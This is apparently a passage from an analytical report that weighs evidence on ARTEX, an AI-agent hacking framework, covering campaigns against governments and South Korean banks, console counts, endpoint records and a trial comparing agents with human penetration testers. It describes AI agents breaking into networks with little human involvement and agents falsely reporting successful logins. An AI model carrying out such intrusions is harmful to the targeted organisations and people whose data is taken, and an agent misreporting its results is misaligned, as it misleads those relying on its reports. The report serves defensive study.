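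The figure of 140 is calculated as 70% of the 200 organisations that the group targeted. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop, the publication Kapko writes for, that about 70% of the targets either had a confirmed compromise or showed evidence that gave moderate confidence of a successful intrusion. Kapko does not report how many organisations fall into each category. The summaries by The Hacker News and Bot Mutiny, which cover the published study in detail, give only the nine and the 12 or more, and Trent credits the 70% to comments in the press.

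American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgment that has credible and plausible support but not enough corroboration to rate higher. If CrowdStrike uses the term in roughly that sense, a break-in is likely but unproven at some of the 140 organisations. The headline described all of them as compromised.

Both of CrowdStrike's figures can still be right, because they measure different things. An attacker who places a webshell on a server has compromised it, but if nobody then uses the webshell, there is no post-exploitation activity to confirm. Vapor Panda would have a reason to leave webshells unused. CrowdStrike describes the group's established mission as "access-development", meaning that it collects footholds for itself or others to use later, and Meyers spoke of mass exploitation in which the attackers drop a webshell and move on.

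CrowdStrike had the agents' transcripts, and in some cases it may also have based its moderate confidence on an agent's report that it had got in. Some of those reports could be false, because models tend to exaggerate. Even if the 140 organisations include all 12 with credential attacks, CrowdStrike has made little or nothing public about nearly 120 others.

Microsoft's finding that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed does not settle the matter, because Storm-0940 is a separate group and one organisation can face many attempts. If agents fail a hundred times at one organisation and then succeed once, the failure rate is 99% by attempts, but the success rate is 100% by organisations.

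The nine cases are well supported by the standards of this field. The figure of 140 is CrowdStrike's estimate of how many organisations Vapor Panda probably got into, and it should be described that way wherever it appears. Even nine intrusions in 11 days, several of them at ministries, would be a lot for a small team.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

Three weeks before the Vapor Panda study, CrowdStrike published a similar one on attacks that targeted South Korean financial companies from late September to early October. The attacker seems to have been one person with little sense of operational security, and the servers contained even more about that person than Vapor Panda's controller did about its operators.

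*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address. That address hosted an ARTEX installation and an open folder, which contained a document instructing a language model, in Chinese, how to carry out penetration tests. The document mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, where CrowdStrike found more open folders with ARTEX settings and session histories from Anthropic's Claude Code. The targets listed in the attacker's records overlapped with those in the news, which strongly links the servers to the bank attacks.

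ARTEX looked for weaknesses and broke into particular services, relying mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker used Claude Code for other tasks. In one session, the attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data and for help finding sales groups on Telegram. In another, the attacker asked for a résumé as a security researcher and supplied an age, an education and a home town in Guangdong, China.

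Much of the press coverage named Claude alongside ARTEX as the attacker's tool, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that the attacker used models from Zhipu AI and xAI in some sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the coverage does not make clear which model was used in the other sessions. The attacker also seems to have reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which would make an account ban even harder.

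The résumé led CrowdStrike to a 26-year-old man in Guangdong, but the evidence linking him to the attacks is much weaker than the evidence for how they worked. A résumé can contain false details or be written for a friend. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike cannot confirm the link. A man who answered a call to the telephone number in CrowdStrike's study told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

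CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Bot Mutiny, relaying the news site BleepingComputer, reports that the records contained no specific plan for making money. Both can be true if the attacker took the data because it was possible and only then considered who might buy it. Cheap agents would make this more common, since attackers no longer need to expect much profit for a break-in to be worth trying.

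This case has something the Vapor Panda study lacks, which is confirmation from victims. Shinhan Bank said that the attacker had obtained personal information about some 25,000 customers, and KB Kookmin Bank reported 119. Yegaram Savings Bank gave a figure of 40,000. At least nine banks had either disclosed an attack or appeared in local media as targets by early October, though CrowdStrike considered the total number of victims unconfirmed. (That these were nine banks and that Vapor Panda had nine confirmed victims is a coincidence.)

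Meyers concluded that AI "allows one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". The South Korean case is good evidence that AI lets one person attack many targets, but weaker evidence that it lets them do so quickly. The accounts of the case don't give times for the stages of any single break-in, and a skilled person with scripts might also manage a campaign against nine banks in one or two weeks. The attacker's skill is more interesting, because someone who leaves a résumé on an attack server is unlikely to be an expert, and this person still got into several banks.

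### Counting consoles

CrowdStrike's two studies examine a few servers closely. Other researchers have counted all the ARTEX consoles they could find on the open internet, without looking at what each one was doing. The consoles are easy to count because almost every copy of ARTEX, including the renamed forks, shows browsers the same small icon, and scanning services record such icons.

Lake found 1,465 exposed hosts for Censys in early November. A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported a count by the security company Intezer, which found consoles at 8,427 internet addresses between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October.

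The Censys and Intezer totals count different things, so they do not show that the number of consoles grew almost sixfold in November. Censys reported how many hosts it detected at about the time of its post, whereas Intezer counted every address that had a console at any time in nearly six months. Intezer's closest equivalent to the Censys number is the roughly 4,200 consoles online in the last week of its data, almost three times as many as Censys found less than three weeks earlier. Some of that difference probably comes from the two scanning methods, but the number of consoles almost certainly rose, since between 900 and 1,300 new ones appeared each week after the withdrawal.

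The growth in ARTEX consoles began before the code was withdrawn, which weakens the case that the withdrawal backfired. Intezer's numbers imply that 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, so nearly 800 of those must date from September and the first days of October, which is around 140 a week. The Hacker News comes close to saying that the withdrawal backfired, writing that pulling the code was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened".

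At almost the same time as the withdrawal, CrowdStrike's study of the bank attacks, published on 7 October, made ARTEX famous. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal. By 24 November other users had forked that translation more than 6,900 times, so the "hundreds" of forks that Wiz mentioned in November cannot be the total for all versions. The withdrawal did not stop the spread, but these figures cannot show what would have happened if the developer had left the original up.

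The count includes everyone who installed ARTEX and left the web page reachable, whether or not they used it in an attack. The Hacker News acknowledges that many of the consoles belong to researchers and red teams, who attack their own organisation or a client with permission. Many other people must have installed it out of curiosity after the October headlines and never entered a target. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) refers to the Censys count as "activity" in its title, but such a scan detects only that the software is running.

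TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed installations in the Censys data were on servers that also had other offensive tools. That would be about 150 hosts. This is better evidence of intent than an ARTEX installation alone, because someone who keeps it with other attack software is more likely to be using it maliciously. But professional testers keep the same collections, so some of these hosts may not belong to criminals.

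One operator can also appear in the count under several internet addresses, because attackers rent servers and later drop them, and Intezer's method counts a console again each time it moves. The median console stayed reachable for eight days. An operator who changed servers that often would have been counted about six times between the withdrawal and 24 November. The true median may be longer than eight days, because about half of all the consoles were still online in the final week, and the count ended before many of them went offline.

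Errors in the other direction are harder to estimate. The count misses operators who put the console behind a password-protected connection, as any competent one would, and those who replace its icon. Several people can also share one console. The true number of operators could therefore be well below 8,427 or, less probably, above it, and the number of attackers among them is unknown.

The consoles' interface languages don't identify the operators either. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one, but the language depends on which version someone installed. The original version is in Chinese, and people who can't read Chinese used it before the translation existed.

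The count does show that ARTEX is widely available. Intezer used the same method to count the other frameworks and found that ARTEX was by far the most widely deployed, although it is the newest. The totals for PentAGI and Cairn are somewhat too low because both were online before June. Thousands of people have evidently managed to install ARTEX, so installation is not a great obstacle. The amount of harm depends on a small fraction of these people. Vapor Panda attacked organisations in at least 14 countries from a single controller, which would add only one to the count of 8,427.

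CrowdStrike also counts attacks directly. Kapko reports that the company saw roughly 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of the month left. Attacks are a better unit to count than consoles because each one is something an attacker did. But these counts cover all agent tools, and only the attacks CrowdStrike can see. Its analysts had also just learned from two sets of servers what ARTEX looks like, so some of the near-tripling in October is probably due to better recognition.

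## Evidence from victims' machines and FBI cases

An endpoint sensor on a victim's machine records which commands ran there and when, so an agent's false claim of success can't mislead an investigator who works from that record. Huntress and Microsoft have published much of the evidence from the victims' side, and an FBI alert combines some of it with other companies' findings.

### Huntress's cases

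Huntress monitors its customers' computers and investigates suspicious activity on them. Its report *ARTEX Intrusions* covers break-ins it calls "ARTEX-assisted", a term that does not rule out a person doing part of the work. Huntress counted more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. Someone pasting in prepared commands could keep up that pace, but would have little time to read each result before choosing the next step.

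This is less than a fifth of the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers gave as a peak for ARTEX. The two figures are compatible because an endpoint sensor records only the programs that start on its own machine. An agent may send a request to a website or sign in to a cloud account without starting a program on any machine with a sensor, though the controller can log the step. Huntress's number is therefore best treated as a minimum for the whole intrusion.

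Any script can run 270 commands in an hour, so speed alone doesn't identify ARTEX. Huntress also found leaked "intent IDs" and strings containing "zz". An intent ID is presumably a label the framework uses to track a task and return each result to the right place in the shared graph. The label has no use on the victim's machine, and probably gets there because a language model writes each command afresh and copies in text from its instructions. The "zz" strings may be throwaway names for test files, since programmers often choose names that sort to the bottom of a list, but that is a guess.

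A leaked label is much better evidence than a high command rate, because a person at a keyboard has no reason to type one. It points to the framework but not to its user. Some of the many forks may use different labels, so a machine without the familiar ones could still have been a target of ARTEX.

Repetition and errors are weaker signs, because human intruders also repeat themselves and make mistakes. Huntress's *Trial, Error, and Typos* reconstructs an attack in which the intruder repeatedly failed to install a tool to keep a connection open, mistyped commands and tried to start a program that was not on the machine, but still deployed ransomware. The kind of mistake may be more informative than the number. Typos suggest a person, because language models seldom mistype. Models do invent options that a program doesn't have, so errors of that kind suggest a model.

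An employee's own software can also look like an attack. The security company Sophos examined a week of records from June 2026 and found that legitimate AI agents on customers' machines were triggering its detection rules. The part of the sensor that judges behaviour cannot distinguish some of these agents' actions from an intruder's. An investigator who has just read about ARTEX could easily mistake a programmer's coding assistant for it.

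Huntress had described a similar pattern before ARTEX existed. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* reported that AI was making attacks faster and noisier but "more commodity than novel", and that they still set off the usual alarms where defenders had basic protections in place. In one case an intruder guessed the password to a remote-access service and ran a script, apparently written by AI, to collect more credentials. Huntress contained the session and removed the intruder. The ransomware attack was also noisy but ended very differently, so a noisy attack does not guarantee that defenders will act in time.

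### The attack through ConnectWise

The ARTEX case with the widest reach went through ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their customers' computers. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, the Chinese state-linked group whose intrusions are the source of the three-hour figure. From 10 to 14 October, according to the dates in Todd's article in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, the group tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft logged more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. That is about 460 attempts per account, or about one every three seconds if they ran day and night.

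The conspicuous part of the campaign failed, but on 15 October the group began to get in by another route, using credentials belonging to ConnectWise applications that customers had already approved. With these, the attackers could sign in as the trusted application without any user's password. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck pointed out to Todd that Microsoft's login service records application sign-ins separately from user sign-ins. A security team that watched only user sign-ins could have missed the break-in.

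Accounts differ on how far the attackers got. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", a tenant being one organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud. YAC News describes only attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts, which is the safer claim to repeat. Neither wording means that the group took data from all of them.

It is also unclear how much of the attack the software ran. Microsoft says that an AI agent drove it. *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds Huntress's own records consistent with that, but describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which gives the operator a larger part than Microsoft's account suggests. The records are weaker support for that account than they seem, because a script can leave the same record on a victim's machine whether an agent or a person wrote and ran it. They would probably also be consistent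 with a skilled operator who used no agent.

### Microsoft's analysis and the autonomous attacker

On 25 November Microsoft published a longer analysis and named six groups that had used ARTEX: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Microsoft's naming scheme, "Typhoon" stands for China and "Sleet" for North Korea. "Storm" with a number is a provisional label for a group that Microsoft is still identifying.

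Storm-3358 is the clearest case of a financially motivated group. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a Cambodia-based group, apparently Storm-3358, that used ARTEX alongside conventional tools against financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia. Salt Typhoon may overlap with CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda, since researchers have linked both to Trend Micro's Earth Estries. Adding up the groups that different companies name would therefore probably count some twice.

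The six groups used ARTEX to carry out network reconnaissance, attack credentials and exploit web applications. These tasks mostly come early in an intrusion and involve a lot of trial and error that an operator would want to automate. Microsoft concludes that the groups used the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows".

Microsoft describes established groups, with their own targets and methods, that have handed particular tasks to software, as they did earlier with scanners and scripts. Unlike those tools, the agents can react to what they find, but the group still decides what the results are for. The agents are therefore more limited than a fully autonomous attacker, which would choose its own victims and goals and carry an intrusion through to the end.

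Others emphasize how little the operators do. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), which draws on operators' own consoles, finds that attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, "often with very little human involvement". Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who wrote of operations that "run with minimal human intervention".

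Amazon's main example is a large-scale theft of credentials for AI models. The attackers used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. Amazon calls the operation "self-sustaining", but the example shows only that it could pay its own running costs, not that it ran with no one in charge.

Check Point has the better evidence on how often people intervened, because a console can record the operator's instructions. Todd reports that the company examined the databases of ten exposed servers, so its evidence is detailed but covers only a few careless operators. Microsoft cannot normally see those instructions, but it has followed some of these groups for years and is well placed to judge whether their methods have changed.

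The two views are mostly compatible. An agent may need almost no supervision while it tests a web application and still be one tool among several in a campaign that people planned. Waiting for those people to make decisions limits how much time the agent saves. If it cuts two days of testing to two hours, but its operator takes another day to review the result and decide what to do, the intrusion still takes more than a day. Kaspersky's study of attacks on educational institutions describes an extreme delay, in which the attackers did nothing for two weeks before they installed an agent.

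### The FBI alert and the three-hour figure

The FBI's alert on ARTEX, published on 13 November, dates malicious use to "at least August 2026", so attackers took up the tool within about five weeks of its release. The alert lists ten targeted sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. It gives no victim counts by sector, and the list is so broad that it does little to help an organisation judge whether it is a likely target.

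The alert's description of what the agents are good at finding is a better guide. These are systems on the edge of an organisation that get less attention than its main applications, such as supplier portals, sales tools and old services that nobody has switched off. Many of the weaknesses in these systems are basic, such as an administrator's password left in a web page's code. Hogue-Spears told Todd that when an organisation's own programmers leave a password in the code, "no vendor ships a patch for it". An organisation can therefore install every update promptly and still be open to this kind of attack.

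The alert also lists what investigators have observed at each stage. During reconnaissance, agents tested what stolen cloud credentials would allow, with checks that took less than a second. To keep their access, they installed remote-control software and reset account passwords. These details come from different intrusions, so a single victim may not have experienced all of them.

Most of the case detail in the FBI alert comes from companies, as YAC News notes, so the alert is not a separate body of evidence. The alert credits Microsoft for its information on the ConnectWise attack. For the attacks in South Korea, it credits CrowdStrike, the security company Zscaler, and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. One method it lists, posing as an administrator with authentication keys that the victim had never changed, closely matches the intrusion at a Greek government body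 in CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda study, so counting it as a further case would be a mistake.

The victims' own statements support what the alert says about South Korea. The FBI says the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank gave figures that add up to about 65,000. Smaller disclosures or later corrections could easily account for the difference.

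The alert's most quoted statement is that some intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". "Initial targeting" most naturally means the attacker's first contact with the victim's systems, before gaining any access, since the figure comes from Microsoft and a victim's records cannot show when an operator typed a name into a console. The period ends when the attacker controls an administrator-level account or system, which may be well before any theft.

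The three hours therefore include the time the attacker spent outside looking for a way in, and the time inside the network could be much shorter. The defenders had half an hour between the foothold and privileged access if the agents needed two and a half hours to get in, and nearly three hours if the agents got in after ten minutes. An attacker who signs in with administrator credentials gains initial and privileged access at once, leaving defenders no time between the two. The three-hour figure is also not a breakout time.

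The figure also covers only "some" intrusions, so it is not an average. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and an attempt that never reaches privileged access has no finishing time. The five days of failed password guessing in October, for example, cannot be counted in any figure of this kind. Even an average over all successful intrusions would not show how often attempts succeed.

People often leave out the qualification when they repeat the three-hour figure. On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations contain fast intrusions without interrupting essential services. In the video that introduced it, Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, again said that attackers using ARTEX had gone from targeting an organisation to privileged access in less than three hours. Otto points out that the announcement did not say how common this was.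 By then the figure had appeared in Microsoft's findings, the FBI's alert, many news articles and the FBI's video, all of which relied on the same observations by Microsoft.

### Where the records have gaps

An endpoint sensor records activity only on the machine where it is installed, and some attackers, including Vapor Panda, prefer machines without one. Investigators of such intrusions therefore lack sensor records from the machines that would be most useful to them.

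This makes it hard to judge how well the sensors work. According to the FBI, agents tried to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts, and endpoint protection blocked them. Todd concludes that "where controls were deployed, they held". But a sensor is sure to record an attempt it blocks, while an unprotected machine would have recorded no alarm if the agents had reached it. The alert also doesn't give the number of attempts, so the evidence shows only that the sensors stopped some agents, not that they usually do.

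The record can also start too late. In the incident behind Huntress' *Codex Red*, which did not involve ARTEX, the sensor was installed on the machine after the compromise had begun. Any timing from such a record is too short because it leaves out the intruder's first steps. The same gap can affect other measurements of speed, since a company that calls for help during an attack often installs the sensor as part of the response.

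Attacks through cloud accounts leave still less evidence on endpoints. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers signed in to Microsoft's cloud as an approved application, without having to run anything on a customer's computer. The evidence was in Microsoft's sign-in records. A description of ARTEX based only on endpoint sensors would include little or nothing about its most far-reaching known attack.

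The way investigators recognise ARTEX also skews the evidence. Investigators attribute an intrusion to ARTEX if the intruder runs hundreds of commands and leaves an intent ID behind. But they will probably record an ordinary case of stolen credentials if the same software signs in with a valid password, runs a few commands and leaves no such label. Known ARTEX cases will therefore be noisier than ARTEX intrusions as a whole. This bias applies to both Huntress's traces and GTIG's judgment that the frameworks give up stealth for speed.

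Publicity, on the other hand, may make investigators too ready to name ARTEX. Otto reports links between ARTEX and recent breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT college admission test. "Linked" could mean that investigators found traces of ARTEX itself, or only that the attacks were fast and repetitive. The breaches are important if ARTEX was involved, but without details of the evidence they add little to what is known about how ARTEX intrusions unfold.

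Each company also sees mainly its own customers. According to a summary of the *Huntress 2026 Cyber Threat Report*, Huntress collected data from more than 4.6 million computers and other endpoints in 2025, most of them at small and medium-sized businesses or reached through the service providers that manage those businesses' systems. Vapor Panda attacked ministries and telephone companies, which are not typical Huntress customers. Microsoft could count 151,000 failed sign-ins because it runs the login service, and it would not have seen the same attempts against a competitor's service.

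The differences between the companies' findings may therefore come from their customers as much as from the attackers. A small business with one part-time administrator is likely to face a criminal with a downloaded copy of ARTEX, while a foreign ministry may face a spy service that also has years of stolen keys, so an average of such cases would not describe either one accurately.

Very few cases have been documented compared with how widely the software has spread. The Hacker News reported 8,427 console addresses. If only one in a hundred belonged to an attacker, attackers would hold about 84 of them, and the published records from victims' machines would cover only a small part of the attacks launched from those addresses.

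## How the tempo compares with human attackers

Mandiant and CrowdStrike publish the most widely quoted figures on how fast attackers worked before ARTEX. The figures cover different parts of an intrusion, and few can be compared directly with what investigators have measured for ARTEX.

### Baselines from before ARTEX

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Dwell time is a poor measure of an attacker's speed because it ends only when someone discovers the intrusion. A spy who takes over a network in an hour and then sits in it for months has a longer dwell time than a ransomware group that works slowly for two days and then demands money. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, thinks the rise probably reflects attackers getting better at evading defences. The median was 122 days both for espionage and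 for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. A larger share of such cases would raise the overall median even if no attacker changed pace.

Mandiant also reports how quickly one criminal group hands its access to a victim's network to another. The first group often gets in through a malicious advertisement, and the second specialises in ransomware or similar attacks. The median time from initial access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

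Twenty-two seconds is too short to negotiate a sale. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware or connection during the original infection, so the two have already agreed on the deal. The figure therefore marks when the second group is able to act, though that group may still wait. The groups reach this machine speed without a language model, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

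Breakout time is closer to what people usually mean by a fast attack. In a summary of its *2026 Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. A year earlier, CrowdStrike (2025) reported an average of 48 minutes and a fastest case of 51 seconds. The company describes the change in the average as a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a 40% reduction in time. The average excludes espionage and intrusions that ended on the first machine, which have no breakout time. Because a few slow cases can raise an average, the typical breakout probably took less than 29 minutes.

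These baselines only partly reflect human speed. A person could hardly look around a machine, choose another and move there in 27 seconds, so the record case was almost certainly scripted. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by groups using AI in 2025 than in 2024. Later baselines may include even more automation. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* includes automated attacks, whereas earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. If CrowdStrike also starts including automated attacks in its breakout times, that change will account for part of any further fall.

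There is no comparable average for ARTEX. The closest figure comes from a single attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), an organisation that reports security flaws to the people affected by them. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, writes that DIVD identified ARTEX as the tool and attributed the attack to an agent acting autonomously. The agent used two zero-days and went from initial access to root privileges, which means full control of a machine, in 12 minutes. That is less than half of CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but breakout time measures how long an attacker takes to move to a second machine, rather than to gain full control of one.

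Other attackers were already this fast before ARTEX was released. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of initial access. In the first half of 2026, according to CrowdStrike (2026), a criminal group called Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. These are extreme cases, as DIVD's may be, so they don't show which kind of attacker is faster on average.

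### Commands per hour

The command rates suggest a much larger gap. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers put ARTEX at more than 1,500 commands an hour and a person at about 40, a difference of about 37 times. Huntress's figure of just over 270 an hour is about 7 times Meyers's figure for a person.

Both ratios depend on the figure of 40 commands for a human attacker, which Trent calls a "ceiling" for a person at a keyboard. If so, the larger ratio fairly compares ARTEX at its fastest with a person at their fastest, but if 40 is closer to an average, it compares ARTEX's best hour with a person's ordinary one. The smaller ratio also divides one company's count by another's, and the two companies may not count the same things. One typed instruction can start several programs, and an endpoint sensor may record each of them, so Huntress might record more than 40 commands for a person when Meyers would count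 40.

Counting commands is also a poor way to measure work, because a person can scan thousands of machines with one command, while an agent may write a separate command for each machine. An agent that issues 37 times as many commands as a person can therefore make much less than 37 times as much progress.

It is also uncertain whether the 1,500 applies to a single network. Bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), a Thai news report, applies both the 1,500 and the 37 to Vapor Panda's whole campaign against more than 200 organisations. If that reading is right, the total has to be divided among the networks under attack at the time. The table shows the result if each network gets an equal share.

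| Networks attacked at once | Commands an hour in each | Compared with a person at 40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | about 37 times as many |
| 5 | 300 | 7.5 times as many |
| 10 | 150 | nearly 4 times as many |
| 37 | about 40 | the same |
| 200 | 7.5 | about a fifth |

An attacker working in 37 networks at once does the work of 37 people, but the defenders in each network still face an ordinary human pace, with as much time between commands as before. To know how quickly to react, defenders need the rate inside a single network, because the rate across the whole campaign measures the attacker's capacity.

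The shares would not be equal, since agents spend more time where they are making progress. Vault Panda's agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about 28 times the human rate, which also suggests that high rates in one network are possible. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, quotes Meyers describing "an entire intrusion operation conducted in minutes from start to finish", though without specifying a single network. Huntress's 270 is the safer figure for defenders to plan with, because it comes from records on a victim's machines, which cannot include commands sent to anyone else.

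Short bursts can mislead in the same way as campaign totals. In an intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI, one of the frameworks related to ARTEX, the security company Elastic found 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds. That rate, about 400 a second, would come to 1.4 million an hour, but it did not last. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reports that the whole intrusion took 16 days and involved eight identities in four cloud accounts.

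### Scripts were already fast

The burst that Elastic recorded is a reason to doubt that machine-speed attacks are new. The requests were about 2.5 milliseconds apart, too close together for a language model to read one answer before sending the next. A prepared script or loop must have sent them, and attackers have had those for decades. Worms were spreading between machines without human help in the 1980s. Mandiant's 22-second figure and CrowdStrike's 27-second figure also show how fast attackers could be before ARTEX.

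The objection is right about single steps, but an intrusion consists of many steps, and choosing the next one usually had to wait for a person. At 40 commands an hour, a person has 90 seconds for each. If a command takes 10 seconds to run, the other 80 are spent reading the result, deciding what to do and typing. Tools that ran every command instantly would raise the rate only to 45 an hour. If a model instead cut the 80 seconds to 3, each command would take 13 seconds in total and the rate would be about 277 an hour, close to what Huntress found.

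The 10 and 3 seconds are guesses, and I have no better claim for them than that they are plausible.

 The conclusion holds, though, whenever a person spends longer deciding than waiting for the tools.

Under the same assumptions, 1,500 commands an hour would require parallel work, because that rate allows only 2.4 seconds per command, less than a single command takes to run. At 13 seconds per command, five or six agents would have to work at the same time, in one network or several.

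CrowdStrike describes the change in similar terms. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes the company's October report on campaigns in which "AI agents make decisions and execute commands". Attackers had already automated the execution of commands. The gain from automating decisions depends on the victim. A ransomware group that meets much the same Windows network every week can script most of its decisions in advance, so an agent may save it little time. An agent can save more time against an unfamiliar web application with its own unusual flaws, because nobody has written a script for it yet.

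### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Attack records cannot settle how agents compare with people, since the two rarely attack the same network under the same conditions. A trial published in December 2025 came close to matching those conditions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional testers with six existing agents and the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX. All worked on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave each professional a student-level account, paid a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only the first ten.

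Participants earned points for each valid weakness according to its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. They earned more for weaknesses that were hard to find and exploit. Anyone who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points.

The best of the ten professional testers scored 111.4. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several companies' models came second with 95.2, ahead of testers who scored 90.0 and 85.8. A version that used only GPT-5 came seventh with 53.2, ahead of five of the testers. The combined version's rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty or on the number of valid findings.

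The trial offers little evidence that agents find weaknesses faster than people. The stronger version of ARTEMIS had nine valid findings in ten hours, while two of the human testers had 13 each. Lin and colleagues found that ARTEMIS typically took longer between submissions than people did. They also found no correlation between a tester's success and the time spent actively typing, since some testers started a scan and came back later for the results, which is another reason not to measure progress by commands per hour.

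ARTEMIS gained more from working in parallel. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS started another agent to investigate it. By contrast, the human tester who came third overall noticed a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it, though other testers reported it.

ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the human testers. About 82% of the stronger version's submissions and 55% of the GPT-5 version's were valid, while eight of the ten testers submitted nothing invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a code that normally means success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

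ARTEMIS's trouble with graphical interfaces also made it miss a serious vulnerability. Eight of the ten testers found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote administration web page, but ARTEMIS reported only lesser flaws in the same system and moved on. Working through text did help it with an old server whose outdated encryption modern browsers reject. The testers gave up when the page would not load, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

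Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but $18 is the price of the version that came seventh in the trial. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional, though it may still be better value because it can work through the night.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked, so the trial doesn't show how either side would fare against real defenders. It also had only eleven serious contenders, too few for a statistical test. The models date from 2025, and Lin and colleagues expected better computer-use agents to remove many of the problems with graphical interfaces, so the list of failures is probably more out of date than the finding about parallel work. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* tested ARTEX itself in November 2026,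 but without a human group for comparison.

### Persistence, adaptation and error

Agents are also unusually slow to give up. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security company that does penetration testing, calls this "volume of fire", meaning the number and breadth of attempts a framework can make. In *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, Elze argues that frameworks like ARTEX can break in this way without new exploits.

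According to Bot Mutiny, the attack on DIVD generated more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. Many of the requests probably came before or after the 12 minutes, since fitting them all in would mean 625 a second. The number of scripts is more impressive, because a person who wrote one every five minutes would need over 200 hours, or about five working weeks, to produce as many.

The ability to run this long depends on the framework as much as on the model. In the university trial, OpenAI's coding agent Codex marked its task complete in under 20 minutes using GPT-5, the same model that ran for 16 hours inside ARTEMIS. Better open-source frameworks can therefore make attacks more persistent even if the models stay the same.

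The volume of fire Elze describes includes follow-up requests that change with the results, so it is more than blind repetition. Meyers similarly said that CrowdStrike watched Vault Panda's agent "learn in real time". People seem to adapt differently. The best human testers in the trial were more likely to use a weakness to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look for another. This may be partly because the task rewarded reports, but the same tendency would be a handicap in an intrusion, where one good foothold is worth more than ten minor flaws.

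Errors matter less to an attacker than to a professional tester, who wastes a client's time and loses credibility by reporting a flaw that isn't there. An attacker's agent that wrongly identifies a login will try to use it, fail and move on, which uses some tokens and adds some entries to the victim's logs. The error becomes serious only if the operator relies on the agent's report, for instance by leaving a network alone because the agent has wrongly reported a foothold there.

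### Stealth and human judgment

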